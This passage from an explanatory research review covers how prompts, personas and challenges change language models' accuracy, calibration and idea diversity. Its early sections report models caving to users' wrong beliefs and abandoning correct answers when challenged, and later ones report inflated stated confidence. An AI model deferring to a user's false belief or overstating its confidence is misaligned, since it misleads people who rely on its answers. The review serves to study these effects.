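| DeepSeek, reasoning on | 56.7% | 54.8% → 51.6% | 63.9% → 57.2% |
| Doubao, reasoning off | 44.3% | 42.1% → 37.8% | 52.7% → 42.5% |
| Doubao, reasoning on | 62.8% | 63.0% → 58.5% | 73.1% → 69.5% |

The instruction worked as intended for Qwen with reasoning on, making its accuracy almost independent of whether the user was right. Without the instruction, its accuracy was 14.9 points higher when the user was right than when the user was wrong. With the instruction, the gap was 1.1 points, and accuracy in both cases was higher than when the user stated no belief.

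On DeepSeek and Doubao, the instruction didn't raise accuracy even when the user was wrong, though it often reduced errors that matched the user's false belief. Among questions that a model got right when no belief was stated, the share with such errors fell by up to 6.5 percentage points. But when the user was wrong and reasoning was off, adding the instruction also turned 21.8% of DeepSeek's right answers and 20.9% of Doubao's into abstentions ("Uncertain").

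Those last two figures count changes in one direction only. Abstentions rose by at most 9.4 points when measured on the same basis as the 6.5-point fall. Some answers would also change if the same question were asked again, but the researchers found the same tendency when they repeated 100 of the questions ten times.

When the user was right, the instruction lowered accuracy in all six settings. The overall effect therefore depends on how often users are right. If they were right half the time, accuracy would rise by less than one point for Qwen and fall by about 2 to 7 points for the other two models, based on the figures in the table. Whether the loss matters depends on the use. A doctor, for example, may prefer "Uncertain" to a wrong answer.

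The wording of the anti-sycophancy prompt may explain some of the abstentions. It also defined "Uncertain" as the reply for insufficient confidence, ambiguity or a lack of reliable information, while the other prompts offered the option without defining it. Testing a neutral prompt with the same definition would separate the effect of the definition from that of the instruction to resist the user.

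### Room to reconsider

Even an objection with no content can improve a model's answers if the model has room to think. Lee asked multiple-choice questions, recorded the model's choice and then objected, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model could write a reply of limited length before committing to a final letter:

| Model and test | Maximum reply | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
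|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC (school science) | 96 tokens | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 points |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC (school science) | 1,024 tokens | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 points |

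With the longer limit, the models corrected more wrong answers, while how often they abandoned correct ones changed much less. All three gains at 1,024 tokens were statistically significant, but Qwen3-8B's loss was the only significant short-reply result. OLMo-2 7B showed no clear change in accuracy at either length. The net effect follows the same break-even condition as any other contrarian prompt, so an objection is more likely to lower accuracy when the model is usually right.

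It's less clear that the objection itself caused the corrections. In the first turn, the model had to pick a letter immediately, so its reply to the objection was its first chance to reason through the question. A neutral request such as "Explain your answer" might have produced many of the same corrections. Testing both prompts would show how much being challenged adds to the effect of reasoning.

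Lee also found that the link between caving and correcting weakened with longer replies. A probe trained to predict which wrong answers a model would correct also helped predict which right answers it would abandon, but only when replies were short. With short replies, steering that reduced caving also reduced corrections. One setting on Qwen3-4B cut caving from 6.1% to zero and corrections from 13.8% to 1.5%. Some of the evidence for this trade-off may therefore come from tests that stop the model before it has finished reasoning.

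A system prompt telling Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect on either rate. Lee tested this prompt only with 96-token replies, which left the model little room to find a reason.

### Models that distrust each other

A prompt can tell models in a group to be hostile to each other before they interact. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) had three models debate multiple-choice questions. Each model answered alone, then revised its answer twice after reading the others' replies. The system prompt gave every pair a score from −1 to 1 for one of three relations: how much they liked each other, how much they trusted each other's statements, or how they responded to each other's proposals. A score of −1 for the third relation meant that a model should move away from what the others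 recommended.

On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fully negative relations reduced the open-weights team's consensus by 40.8% to 54.4% compared with prompts that mentioned no relations. Accuracy fell by only 7.5% to 14.1%. These declines are proportional, so a 10% decline from 70% accuracy would leave 63%.

A hostile model can prevent a lot of agreement without making nearly as many answers wrong, because consensus and accuracy are measured differently. Consensus here means that all three models end up agreeing on a question where they first disagreed. Accuracy is based on the majority vote on every question, so two models can outvote a hostile third, and questions on which all three agreed from the start still count.

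Across both teams and both factual tests, fully positive relations usually left accuracy below the level with no stated relations, although the open-weights team was more accurate with them than with fully negative ones. Fully positive relations could also make agreement more frequent but less reliable. On MMLU-Pro, the open-weights team resolved 76.9% of its initial disagreements with positive influence, compared with 33.8% with negative influence, but 58.4% of the agreed answers were right, compared with 66.9%.

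Even telling the models that all their relationships were neutral lowered consensus and accuracy in all 12 comparisons on factual questions. So some of the damage from hostile prompts may come from mentioning relationships in a task that doesn't need them. For factual work, Shen and colleagues recommend leaving relationships out of the prompt unless a test on the actual task shows a benefit.

### Challenging a unanimous answer

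A devil's-advocate prompt can be more useful when it comes with evidence. *Unanimously Wrong* describes a medical system that samples eight answers from one model and, if they all agree, searches for evidence against that answer. The model then answers eight more times with the retrieved documents and a devil's-advocate instruction that allows but doesn't require it to change its answer. The keep rate is the share of these new answers that match the original.

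When Qwen3-8B was challenged on three medical exams, its majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases where the original was wrong, and in 3.3% to 5.5% of cases where it was right. Llama-3.1-8B changed its answers much more readily, including up to 28.3% of those that were right, so the effect of the same challenge can depend on the model.

Nearly all of the effect came from the contrary documents. On the MedQA exam, Qwen's first eight samples agreed on 746 questions, and the devil's-advocate instruction alone overturned none of those answers. Irrelevant documents overturned 1.0% of the wrong ones. The contrary documents with a neutral instruction overturned 12.0% of the wrong answers and 3.6% of the right ones. This separated wrong answers from right ones almost as well as using the documents with the devil's-advocate instruction.

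Adopting the new answer whenever the challenge overturns the old one would still lower accuracy. Only 100 of the 746 unanimous answers were wrong. At the rates for the neutral instruction, the challenge would overturn about 12 wrong answers and 23 right ones, so more right answers would be lost than gained even if every overturned wrong answer were corrected.

The system uses the challenge to decide when to abstain. It combines the keep rate with a measure of whether the eight original explanations support one another, and answers only if the combined score is above a threshold. The researchers set that threshold using questions with known answers, so that the error rate among answered questions should stay below a chosen limit. With a limit of 15%, the system answered 55.3% of the unanimous MedQA questions and got 9.0% of those wrong. It would have got 13.4% wrong if it had answered them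 all. In a hospital, the unanswered questions would go to a clinician, along with the documents that had challenged the answer.

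## How steering changes confidence and calibration

A system that abstains when its confidence is low works only if wrong answers tend to get lower confidence than right ones. A persona can disrupt this pattern by changing the model's stated confidence, even when its answers don't change. In the closest tests so far, an expert persona raised stated confidence and a layperson persona lowered it, while accuracy stayed about the same. There is almost no direct evidence about contrarian personas.

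### Two ways to score confidence

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Researchers sort N answers into bins by confidence, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compute

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and the other two terms are the average accuracy and confidence in that bin. The Brier score instead compares confidence with the outcome for each answer:

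Brier = (1/N) Σ (c_i − y_i)²

c_i is the confidence in answer i, from 0 to 1, and y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better on both measures.

Suppose a model under a neutral prompt gets 80% of its answers right and always reports 80% confidence. Each right answer scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each wrong one scores 0.8² = 0.64, so its average, the Brier score, is 0.16. If the same model under a persona prompt gets 60% right and always reports 90% confidence, its Brier score is 0.33.

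When the confidence is the same for every answer, the score splits into two parts, an identity that *Scalable Delphi* (2026) uses to score models' risk estimates:

Brier = q(1 − q) + (c − q)²

where q is the accuracy and c the confidence.

| Invented example | Neutral prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (q) | 80% | 60% |
| Confidence (c) | 80% | 90% |
| ECE | 0 points | 30 points |
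| q(1 − q) | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| (c − q)² | 0 | 0.09 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.33 |

About half of the increase comes from lower accuracy and half from overconfidence. ECE alone would not have shown the loss of accuracy if the persona's confidence had also fallen to 60%.

A model that reports 80% confidence in every answer and gets 80% of them right has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. A third measure, AUROC, detects this problem. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than a coin toss.

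Small tests can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. In simulations for *Scalable Delphi*, perfectly calibrated estimates had an expected calibration error (ECE) of up to about 4 or 5 points by chance when each estimate covered 40 tasks. With 1,507 tasks, the ECE was at most about 0.6 points.

### Where the confidence comes from

Researchers can measure a model's confidence in three ways. The first is to ask the model to state it as a number or a phrase. For example, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives the model ten phrases to choose from, ranging from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). The second is to use the probability the model assigns to the answer's tokens. The third is to ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree.

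The probability a model gives an answer can differ greatly from the confidence it states. In the earlier invented example, the model, prompted as a Victorian physician, had a 27% chance of choosing "air" as the next word. If it samples "air", it may then write that it is certain.

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, compared several measures of confidence on the same questions. Llama-3-70B answered a little over a third of the PhD-level physics questions correctly. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 47.0 points for stated confidence, 25.5 for token probability and 56.4 for a method that combined agreement among three samples with the stated numbers. The last figure may understate how well sampling can work, because the researchers set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero. If that setting also applied to the repeated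 samples, they would have been nearly identical, and their agreement would be little evidence that an answer was correct.

The tone of an answer can also change while the stated probability stays the same. "Probably contaminated water. Confidence: 90%" and "Contaminated water, beyond any doubt. Confidence: 90%" get the same ECE and Brier score, but a reader who goes by the wording would trust the second more. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) found that, in situations that called for uncertainty, one model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time in words, 27% of the time when it could abstain, and 80% of the time when it had to give a number. A persona that makes the wording more hesitant could therefore leave the number as inflated as before.

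Ordinary rewording seems to matter less. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for their confidence using two different wordings, and the answers correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) also found stated confidence largely stable across prompts, though less so in smaller models. However, a persona could easily raise every confidence score by ten points without lowering the correlation.

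### Experts and laypeople

Xu and colleagues told Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o to answer as an expert in the subject, a layperson or a randomly chosen person. The questions covered physics, chemistry and biology from high school to PhD level. In one prompt, the model read ten questions and estimated how many it could answer correctly. In another, it answered them. The researchers then calculated

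overplacement = (confidence − accuracy, as the persona) − (confidence − accuracy, as itself)

All three models scored above zero with the expert persona and below zero with the layperson persona. Accuracy hardly changed, so the scores differed mostly because the models' estimates shifted.

A positive score means the expert persona raised confidence relative to accuracy, compared with the model's default. The expert wasn't necessarily overconfident, because the default estimates on easy questions tended to be too low, and a higher estimate could have been closer to the truth.

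With the layperson persona, the model gave a lower estimate of its score, which would be sensible for a real layperson. But its performance didn't fall to match, so the estimate was a poor prediction of its own score. Similarly, the "bad student" persona still solved 91% of grade-school maths problems.

Llama and Claude were also less confident when given female personas than male ones, again with little change in accuracy, while GPT-4o's confidence hardly varied. The paper contradicts itself about race, describing an Asian persona as more confident than others in one place and as underconfident in another. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

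Even without a persona, a model's calibration can change when it estimates its confidence separately from its answer. On 100 hard factual questions, GPT-4o got 31% right and reported 87% confidence when it gave both together. When it made the estimate separately, it got 36% right and estimated 25%, so it went from overconfident to less severely underconfident.

Personality prompts also affect confidence. In *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) had five models rate how relevant documents were to a search query and state their confidence from 0 to 100. Each prompt made the model high or low in one of the "Big Five" personality traits. Highly conscientious personas were confident both when they were right and when they were wrong. Highly neurotic ones were less overconfident but doubted more of their right answers. Personas low in conscientiousness gave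 the best balance between confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones.

A misleading detail can also lower a model's accuracy without lowering its confidence. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) added an irrelevant passage to 60 graduate economics problems, and the accuracy of 38 models fell by 12.3 percentage points. In separate calls, the models rated the altered problems as slightly easier (by 0.18 on a ten-point scale), but this effect is marginal (p = 0.071) and a difficulty rating is only a rough measure of confidence.

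### Asking for more or less confidence

A prompt can also ask for caution directly, without assigning a persona. In *SteerConf*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025) told GPT-3.5 to be very cautious and give most of its answers low confidence. On an object-counting test with an ordinary prompt, only about half of the answers the model gave with 100% confidence were right. With the cautious prompt, about 90% of its 100%-confidence answers were right, as were about 10% of its 10%-confidence answers. The model's confidence now helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, which lowering every number equally would not have done.

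In the original experiments, Llama 3's stated confidence rose gradually as the instructions went from very cautious to very confident. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026), which later tested the method, quotes the "very confident" prompt as instructing the model to "tend to give high confidence on almost all of the answers".

Zhou and colleagues don't rely on any one of these prompts. Their method asks each question five times, with instructions ranging from very cautious to very confident, and computes

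c = μ × κ_ans × κ_conf, where κ_conf = 1 / (1 + σ/μ)

Here μ is the average stated confidence, σ is its standard deviation across the five prompts, and κ_ans is the share of the five answers that match the most common one. Suppose the stated confidences are 50%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%, and all five answers agree. The average is 78%, but the spread reduces the final confidence to about 64%. If one answer differs, the final confidence falls to about 51%.

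Averaged over seven tests, the method cut ECE from 41.8 to 20.7 points for GPT-3.5 and from 23.3 to 16.2 for GPT-4. Having GPT-4 reason step by step instead cut its ECE more, to 10.7, and combining the two cut it to 7.2. Because both multipliers are at most 1, the formula can never raise the average confidence. This helps when a model is overconfident but may worsen calibration that is already good. On business ethics questions, for example, adding the method to step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's ECE from 6.1 to 9.3.

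Studies of models' internals also suggest that stated confidence can be changed separately from the answer. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) shifted activations along a direction associated with high stated confidence while the model was reporting its confidence, not while it was solving the problem. Stated confidence rose or fell roughly in proportion to the shift. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identified a small set of model components that inflate stated confidence, and suggests that post-training may strengthen this tendency.

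### Emergency physicians in primary care

*The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of personas and calibration, measured confidence from token probabilities. It tested five medical models: four versions of HuatuoGPT-o1, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and Google's MedGemma-27B. One-sentence system prompts, such as "You are a [role]", gave the model the role of an emergency physician, an emergency nurse or a helpful assistant. The study also tested bold and cautious versions of the physician, and a condition with no persona.

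In the main task, triage, the models chose whether a patient should stay home, seek routine care or seek emergency care. One set of cases came from 1,466 emergency patients with a suspected stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a brief blockage of blood to the brain), and another had 201 routine primary-care cases. To measure calibration, the researchers converted each model's scores for the three options into probabilities and calculated the ECE.

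Compared with the non-medical prompts, the two medical personas had roughly these effects:

| | Emergency cases | Primary-care cases |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Up by as much as 20 points | Down by about 10 points |
| ECE | Down by as much as 20 points (better) | Up (worse) |
| Written answer matches the most probable option | Up about 4 points for the 72B model, mixed for others | Down about 20 points for some smaller models |

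Across all cases combined, the gains and losses largely cancelled out, leaving a modest improvement. (The paper's abstract calls the primary-care losses comparable to the emergency gains, but its results section gives the smaller figure of about 10 points.)

The last row matters for interpreting the calibration result because ECE here describes the option with the highest probability, which isn't always the one the model writes. When they differ, a patient could receive advice that the calibration score doesn't describe.

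The study also measured risk posture in two ways. "Risk propensity" is the share of all cases that a model sends to emergency care. "Risk sensitivity" is the ratio of errors that overstate urgency to errors that understate it. Medical personas raised propensity by up to 0.21 and sensitivity by up to 0.76, depending on the model.

This suggests that the reversal comes from how often the persona chooses "emergency". If most of the suspected stroke patients did need emergency care, a persona that chooses it more often will be right more often, even if it is no better at assessing individual cases. The same tendency will make it wrong more often in primary care. Abdullahi and colleagues similarly describe personas as "behavioral priors", tendencies that suit some settings and not others. They didn't test a primary-care physician persona, which might have shown whether matching the role to the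 setting prevents the loss.

The bold and cautious instructions had inconsistent effects across models. When prompted to act as a cautious physician rather than a bold one, HuatuoGPT-72B sent slightly more patients to emergency care (0.72 against 0.69), but MedGemma sent slightly fewer (0.85 against 0.87). A developer would need to test either word on the particular model before using it as a safety control.

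A separate test used 466 patient questions designed to provoke unsafe advice. Three language models judged the replies and generally ranked those from medical personas as safer, more helpful and more accurate, but two of the judges were also models under test. Three clinician co-authors, who didn't know which persona had written each reply, also preferred the medical personas for safety. They saw only cases on which all the model judges had agreed, so their preference may be weaker on ordinary questions. When the clinicians judged the quality of the reasoning behind triage decisions, they reported low confidence in 95.9% of their responses.

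### Contrarian and overconfident personas

A literature search found no study that gave a model a contrarian persona and compared its stated confidence with its accuracy. The search didn't properly cover contrarian forecasting prompts, so relevant work may exist there.

Several experiments come close to testing how a persona or contrarian prompt changes calibration. The "very confident" instruction in *SteerConf* calls for high confidence scores but assigns no character or contrary view. Abdullahi and colleagues tested a bold physician persona but report its risk posture, not its calibration. Chen and colleagues tested a disagreeable persona, but they measured its judgements of relevance, not its confidence in factual claims. Its relevance ratings generally matched human ratings better than the default's did. On one set of documents, for example, DeepSeek-V3's agreement with human ratings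 beyond chance rose from 0.275 to 0.308, where 1 would be perfect.

Contrarian prompts could make a model either overconfident or underconfident, as two invented examples show. Suppose a model with a flat-earther persona gets 5% of questions about the planet right but states 95% confidence. Its ECE is 90 points and its Brier score is about 0.86. Suppose instead that a prompt to question the accepted view leaves accuracy at 90% but lowers stated confidence to 60%. The ECE is then 30 points and the Brier score is 0.18, twice what it would be if the model stated 90% confidence. This second outcome would resemble the shift from right answers to "Uncertain" under some instructions to resist the user. Nobody seems to have measured which way a mild contrarian prompt moves confidence.

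### How well people predict a persona

Calibration can also describe how well people's expectations of a model match its behaviour, as distinct from how well the model's own confidence matches its accuracy. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, asked 246 American adults to predict how a chatbot based on Llama-3.1-8B would behave. The chatbot had one of two system prompts. One described a helpful assistant, and the other described a "bold, independent AI" that would play any character the user proposed.

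Participants read the system prompt, rated six traits such as empathy and sycophancy, chatted for ten minutes and rated the traits again. The researchers compared these ratings with scores calculated from the model's activations, using persona vectors. On a scale from −1 to 1, the typical error was:

| | Assistant | Role-playing persona |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction before the chat | 0.57 | 0.63 |
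| Rating after the chat | 0.64 | 0.69 |

Both differences between the prompts were statistically significant, but small compared with the errors people made about the assistant. In simulated conversations, the role-playing persona's scores also moved slightly more after each message, which may have made it harder to predict. Talking to the chatbot didn't help people predict it, even when the researchers compared both sets of ratings with the same initial scores. Yet over two such sessions, participants who never saw the model's scores became 0.41 points more confident, on a seven-point scale, that they could predict its behaviour.

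Participants who saw a display of the scores in their second session made smaller errors. This is partly expected because the researchers marked the ratings against the same measurements that produced the display. Those measurements can also disagree with the text. One participant described the role-playing chatbot as "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The researchers counted this as a large error because the chatbot's activation score for empathy was negative on every turn, although its replies read as supportive.

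## Whether personas make ideas more original and more varied

A persona that makes exam answers worse might still help with brainstorming, which has no correct answers. In experiments so far, giving each session a different persona has made the combined pool of ideas more varied. The evidence that personas make individual ideas more original is mixed, and in a large study with human raters, they made ideas less novel but more useful.

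A set of ideas can be original without being varied, or the reverse. Suppose ten sessions each propose a use for an empty tin can, and all suggest a drum kit for hamsters. Each idea is unusual, but the set has no variety. If they instead suggest a pencil pot, a candle holder, a biscuit cutter and so on, the set is varied but every idea is ordinary.

### Two tasks and how researchers score them

The Alternative Uses Task is to list unusual uses of an everyday object, such as a book or a fork. The Divergent Association Task is to name ten nouns that are as unrelated to each other as possible. Researchers have given both tasks to people and to models.

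Most automatic scores for these tasks depend on an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score for the nouns is

score = 100 × average of (1 − cosine similarity) over all pairs of nouns

If a list has just three nouns, "cat", "dog" and "justice", with invented similarities of 0.8 between the two animals and 0.1 between each animal and "justice", the distances are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, and the score is 67. Replacing "dog" with "volcano" would raise the score. The formula only compares words within one list, so a model could give every user the same well-spread list and score highly each time.

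For alternative uses, Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, rely mainly on four scores:

- Originality is the average distance from each use to the nearest common use. The common uses come from the same model, which lists them when asked for ordinary ones.
- Flexibility is the number of different categories of use, divided by the number of uses.
- Diversity is the size of the region that the whole set of uses spans in the embedding space.
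- Validity is the share of uses that a second model accepts as admissible and well formed.

The validity check comes first because nonsense is far from everything else and would otherwise look highly original. The check doesn't test factual truth, so "boost a phone signal", a well-formed use for a tin can, could pass even if a can does nothing to the signal. Moon and colleagues also had the second model rate how useful each idea was, which is closer to measuring whether it would work. Those ratings correlated at 0.60 with the average of two human raters' scores, while the two humans' scores correlated at 0.75 with each other.

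Embedding similarity depends on wording as well as meaning. In an example from Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, two people both suggested eating more fruit, but in different words, and their suggestions had a similarity of only 0.37. A model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71, largely because both included sensors, tracking and an app.

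The choice of measure can change whether people or models come out as more varied. Moon and colleagues had human-written uses for three objects. These were less varied than uses from a model with no persona when measured by average cosine distance (0.149 against 0.195), but more varied when measured by the diversity score in the list above (2.26 against 1.20).

### Why separate sessions begin with the same idea

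Deng and colleagues avoid the wording problem by sorting ideas into categories. Their participants invented fitness products, and a model assigned each product one of nine fitness goals, one of nine psychological needs and one of ten physical forms. For example, a portable dumbbell set for holidays counts as strength, convenience and traditional equipment. A second model's labels matched the first's 77% of the time. The main score is the number of these 28 categories that a group of ideas covers.

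The experiment had 99 people and 99 separate GPT-4o sessions, each of which proposed ten products one at a time with its earlier ideas in view. Two more sets of 99 sessions used personas. One used creative personas, well-known figures in the fitness business such as the founder of Lululemon. The other used ordinary personas that the researchers picked at random from a public collection of more than 200,000. These included a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding and an award-winning ink chemist.

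To compare the conditions, the researchers repeatedly drew groups of ten participants and averaged the results:

| | Categories in 100 ideas | Categories in the ten first ideas | New categories per idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 26.34 | 14.29 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 18.76 | 8.71 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o, creative personas | 22.98 | 12.32 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary personas | 24.35 | 14.05 | 0.88 |

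The last column measures how quickly a single participant moves into new categories, with a maximum of 3. People and the default model did this at the same rate, so each GPT-4o session was about as varied as a person's. The sessions lacked variety as a group because they all started in much the same place, as the middle column shows.

Deng and colleagues attribute this to how knowledge is distributed among people. Each person knows a different small part of the world, so a birdwatcher might propose a hiking app that follows migration routes, and a software engineer who hates exercise might propose a game. A language model learns from both people's writing, but each new session draws on the same blend of everything it learned. Post-training narrows that blend further.

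Raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, barely increased the variety of GPT-4o's ideas. Across 990 ideas, the number of categories rose from 22 at a temperature of 1.0 to 23 at 1.5, and at 2.0 the output was often too garbled to categorise.

### Ordinary personas and famous ones

On this account, a persona changes where the session starts, so the characters need to differ widely from one another. Their creativity shouldn't matter, because using an entrepreneur's name doesn't give the model his talent. Fitness entrepreneurs appear in the same articles and discuss the same products, which may be why they added less variety to GPT-4o's first ideas than the library campaigner and the ink chemist did.

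However, ordinary personas lowered the rate of new categories from 1.02 to 0.88, so the ideas within each session varied less. Deng and colleagues call this fixation, a term from the psychology of human creativity for getting stuck on one's early ideas. Both the earlier ideas and the persona stay in the text that the model continues from.

The researchers tried to reduce fixation by having the model write ten short titles, revise them to be bolder and more different from one another, and only then expand them. They counted distinct combinations of goal, need and form among 83 participants per condition. People produced 196 combinations. GPT-4o produced 85 by default, 152 with the procedure, and 240 with the procedure and ordinary personas. A similar procedure didn't help people, who produced 184 combinations with it. Part of the model's gain may come from writing all ten ideas together, since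 the improvement over personas alone was smaller when the model still had to submit ideas one by one.

The researchers repeated the study with a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| GPT-5.6 Sol | Categories in 100 ideas | Categories in the ten first ideas | New categories per idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 16.28 | 4.22 | 0.99 |
| Creative personas | 21.89 | 12.99 | 0.82 |
| Ordinary personas | 22.71 | 13.05 | 0.82 |
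| Ordinary personas and the revision procedure | 26.05 | 15.10 | 1.22 |

Ten first ideas with identical labels would cover three categories, so 4.22 means nearly all the default sessions opened with the same kind of product. Personas therefore changed the first idea more than they had with GPT-4o. The choice between ordinary and creative personas mattered less than it had with GPT-4o, and the two types were statistically indistinguishable on first ideas. One possible reason is that newer models follow any persona prompt more fully.

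Deng and colleagues conclude that models given personas plus the revision procedure produce more diverse ideas than people do. On combinations, this is also true of GPT-5.6 Sol (68, against 59 for people, in groups of ten). But people were still slightly more diverse than Sol on categories, and more diverse than every model in every condition on one of the two embedding measures. A safer conclusion is that the combined method brings models to about the human level, and past it on some measures.

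Nobody rated these ideas for novelty or usefulness, so the study can't show whether a pool gained categories by adding many bad products.

### Choosing personas as a set

If variety depends on the distance between personas, one could choose personas that are far apart. Moon and colleagues search a pool of 997 persona descriptions for the five that will together produce the most varied answers. They measure distances only between the descriptions, so the same five can be used for any task.

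They compare two aims. One is to represent the whole pool, and the other is to get as far apart as possible. For the second aim, the method picks the set S that maximises

min d(p, p′) over all pairs of personas p, p′ in S

which is the distance between the two most similar members. Each aim has a version that selects from the existing pool and a version that also generates new personas, which makes four methods. The researchers tested them with Google's Gemma 4 31B on seven objects:

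| Personas | How the method finds them | Diversity of uses |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.42 |
| Random | Picks five at random | 1.54 |
| Coverage | Selects five that between them lie close to 90% of the pool | 1.50 |
| Dispersion | Selects five that are as far apart as possible | 1.96 |
| Uniform-coverage sampling | Generates personas to fill the space evenly | 2.21 |
| Evolution | Rewrites isolated personas to be more isolated still, then selects for distance | 2.53 |

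The five representative personas did no better than five random ones. A representative set would suit an opinion survey, but outliers were more productive when the task was to think of unusual uses for a fork.

Only the evolutionary method produced large gains. Compared with no persona, it raised diversity by 78.8% and originality by 26.1%, while random personas raised them by 8.7% and 10.2%. With evolved personas, 98.5% of the uses were valid, practically the same as with no persona, and the average usefulness rating fell slightly, from 4.30 to 4.08 out of 5.

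The 78.8% depends a lot on the choice of measure. The average cosine distance between uses rose only about 14%, from 0.188 to 0.214. The link between varied personas and varied answers is also weaker than the table suggests. Across 14 sets of personas, the two correlated at 0.40 on this task, with a 90% interval from −0.19 to 0.78.

In one control condition, the researchers replaced the personas with gibberish of about the same length. The diversity score rose to 3.14, higher than for any real persona in the table, and average cosine distance was also higher, at 0.233. Only 69% of the uses were valid, but the diversity scores already exclude the invalid ones. So a rise in diversity isn't good evidence that the model has taken up a new point of view, since meaningless text can also move it away from its usual answers. Evolved personas have the advantage of adding variety while keeping nearly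 all the answers usable.

Asking directly for creativity had a larger effect than any persona. With an existing prompt asking for creative uses and no persona, diversity was 5.15 and originality was 17.15. Adding evolved personas raised these to 6.11 and 17.65. But with both, usefulness fell to 3.38, a much larger drop than personas alone caused.

Asking for creativity can also lower the score. On the noun task, Gemma scored 89.13 with the standard instructions and 86.05 with a different prompt that told it to answer creatively. Random personas made almost no difference (89.15). One guess is that the standard instructions, which already ask for unrelated words, left little room for improvement, and that "be creative" led the model to a narrower set of words that people associate with creativity.

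### Teams that must agree on one idea

The least encouraging result for personas comes from *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026; not the team that tested expert personas on MMLU). In this study, groups of three or six models discussed a problem and settled on one idea. Some problems were realistic, such as plastic waste and staff turnover, and others were deliberately strange, such as a pandemic that spreads when people say the word "sorry".

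Five people rated each idea for novelty and usefulness without knowing its source, and the creativity score was the product of the two ratings. A model had first rewritten every idea in the same plain style, so that the raters wouldn't reward good prose.

The researchers compared three persona conditions using GPT-4.1. In one, the models were labeled only "Agent 1", "Agent 2" and so on. In the other two, they received descriptions of creative personas based on real participants in the study, with either the same persona for the whole team or a different one for each member.

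| Team | Novelty | Usefulness | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personas | 0.541 | 0.534 | 0.269 |
| Same persona for all | 0.461 | 0.587 | 0.258 |
| Different personas | 0.480 | 0.585 | 0.267 |

Personas lowered novelty and raised usefulness, and both changes were statistically significant. Creativity did not differ significantly, partly because it was calculated by multiplying the two scores, so the changes roughly cancelled out. Someone who needs a workable plan might well prefer the teams with personas, though the teams without them might be better for finding an unfamiliar starting point.

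How the models worked together mattered much more than their personas. Without personas as a factor, GPT-4.1's creativity score was 0.212 when the models proposed and rated ideas without discussing them, and 0.308 when they repeatedly proposed a new idea and compared it with the existing ones. The largest difference between persona conditions was 0.011. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, did about equally well at its high setting under every form of discussion, but the researchers didn't compare it with and without personas.

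### How all of these results can hold

Deng and colleagues counted everything that 99 sessions produced, whereas Hu and colleagues scored only the one idea each team kept after discussion. Personas could have made the agents' opening suggestions more varied without affecting Hu and colleagues' scores, because the teams discarded most of those suggestions. A fairer test of variety would give each of many teams its own personas and compare their final ideas.

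The studies also use different measures of originality. Moon and colleagues count a use as original if it is far from the same model's ordinary uses, whereas human raters compare an idea with what they already know. A persona can easily move a model away from its usual answers and toward ones a person would find familiar.

Novelty may have fallen because a description of a real person anchors the discussion to things such a person would plausibly suggest, which would be more practical and less strange. With no persona, GPT-4.1 tends toward exotic ideas when it can talk at length. In one highly rated conversation about plastic waste, the team moved from economic incentives to blockchain, then to biotechnology and living organisms. The fixation results fit this explanation, since the model explored less in each session when it had a persona. Hu and colleagues separately found that wide-ranging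 conversations led to more creative ideas. But nobody has tested whether anchoring lowered the novelty ratings.

The raters scored ideas from model teams as far more novel than ideas from human teams (0.532 against 0.309) and about equally useful. Yet people's ideas were more varied than a default model's. Both findings can hold if a model gives each user a more novel idea than they would have had alone, but gives many users the same idea.

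### Creative priming

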